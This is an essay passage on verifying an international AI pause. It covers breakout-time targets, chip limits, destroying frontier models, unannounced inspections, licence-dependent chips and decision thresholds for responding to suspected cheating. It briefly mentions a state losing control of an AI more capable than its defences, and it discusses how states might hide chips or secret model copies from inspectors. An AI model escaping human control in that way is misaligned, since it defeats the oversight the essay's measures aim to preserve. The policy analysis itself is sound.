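All these steps take time. Suppose a private inquiry takes a month, consultation a week, an inspection two months to arrange and complete, and sanctions another six months to have an effect. The whole sequence takes about nine months. If a state needs only four months to break out, its rival can finish the inspection but has less than a month left for anything else.

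A proposal from September 2026 would therefore set the limits of an AI pause by working backwards from a target breakout time, meaning the time needed to get from the AI that the pause permits to AI that could fully automate its own improvement or help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal is modeled on the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed for one year, but the proposal's target is two to three years. The longer target allows for error, because AI speeds up AI research and makes progress hard to predict. If the true time is a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years leaves one year, which is enough for the whole sequence, while an estimate of two years leaves eight months, which is slightly too short.

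Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each developer fewer chips. They could also permit stronger models in exchange for tighter limits on chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers would tighten the limits for everyone, without accusing anybody.

The proposal would require a large sacrifice. It suggests destroying at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, because they could already speed up AI research considerably. Destroying them would not return the world to an earlier stage, since models anyone can download are, by the proposal's estimate, only six to eight months behind. A state could also keep a secret copy of a destroyed model on a few hard drives, making its real breakout time shorter than the official one. Limits on chips are probably the more dependable part of the plan, because chips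 are much harder to hide.

Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI and because they thought inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

Plan A would put much of each country's new computing power within the other side's reach. The United States might build new data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new computers without bombing its territory and, ideally, without killing anyone. A government with that option has less to fear from waiting another month for evidence, because its response will still work later. But a response that does so little harm is also tempting to use early, and like Plan A's kill switches,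 it would leave any hidden chips intact.

A lock that needs regular renewal would suit weak evidence better. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving their licences. A government could let a licence lapse while inspectors investigated and then renew it, though it might also abuse this power to extract concessions on other matters.

Reducing the harm that a breakout could do also makes waiting safer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this for an open competition without limits on AI progress. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Its model is the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike reduced the need to fire at the first warning.

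Resilience reduces L, the loss from an unanswered breakout. If L fell from 1,000 to 400, the threshold for force in the table would rise from 27% to about 54%, and the threshold for an inspection would rise from 1.5% to 3.75%. A 3% suspicion would then justify only an inquiry and consultation. A government can build resilience without the rival's agreement, and could combine it with a treaty. Resilience offers less protection if the cheating state loses control of its AI, because defences against a rival's weapons may not stop a system more capable than the people who built those defences.

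### When the early steps give too much away or take too long

A graduated response can warn a guilty state that it is under suspicion. Suppose consultation gives the state time to hide its work, reducing the chance that a later inspection gives a worrying result from 90% to 50%. A clean inspection then lowers suspicion from 8.5% to only 5.2%, compared with 1.1% without the warning.

The accuser can avoid this by skipping the consultation. After the private inquiry, suspicion in the example was already well above the threshold for an inspection, and an unannounced inspection that found nothing would have reduced it to 0.7%. MIRI's draft lets a party request an inspection without first sending a complaint. A cheat would find it difficult to move thousands of chips out of a building within 24 hours while foreign officials search the vehicles. Consultation makes more sense when the evidence is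 hard to move or an innocent explanation is likely. A warning may also frighten a cheat into stopping, which is a success even if nobody proves the violation.

The objection that inspections expose secrets is stronger, because the exposure is permanent. Suppose visiting a military data centre does 15 units of additional harm, whether or not the host is cheating. The threshold for an inspection then rises from 1.5% to about 5%, and a 3% suspicion no longer justifies one. Inspectors could instead measure the building's electricity use and heat from outside, which reveals less and might be enough to rule out a large training run.

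Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites and tell inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement. But their draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Smaller countries would have good reason to worry about what the two most powerful members might learn.

A very short breakout time is the hardest case. Sabotage and force may be the only responses in the table that are strong and fast enough, but at a probability of 3% they still do far more harm than good.

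A suspicious government needs a quick, reversible response that was agreed before any suspicion arose. For example, if both sides switched off their large declared data centres for two weeks, this might avert a fifth of the loss at a cost of 5. The shutdown would then be justified at any probability above 2.5%, so a 3% suspicion would be just enough. But if the forbidden work is happening at a site that nobody has found, the shutdown averts almost nothing, and the government can do little at 3% except keep looking. Only tighter limits, set before anyone cheated, would have given it more time.
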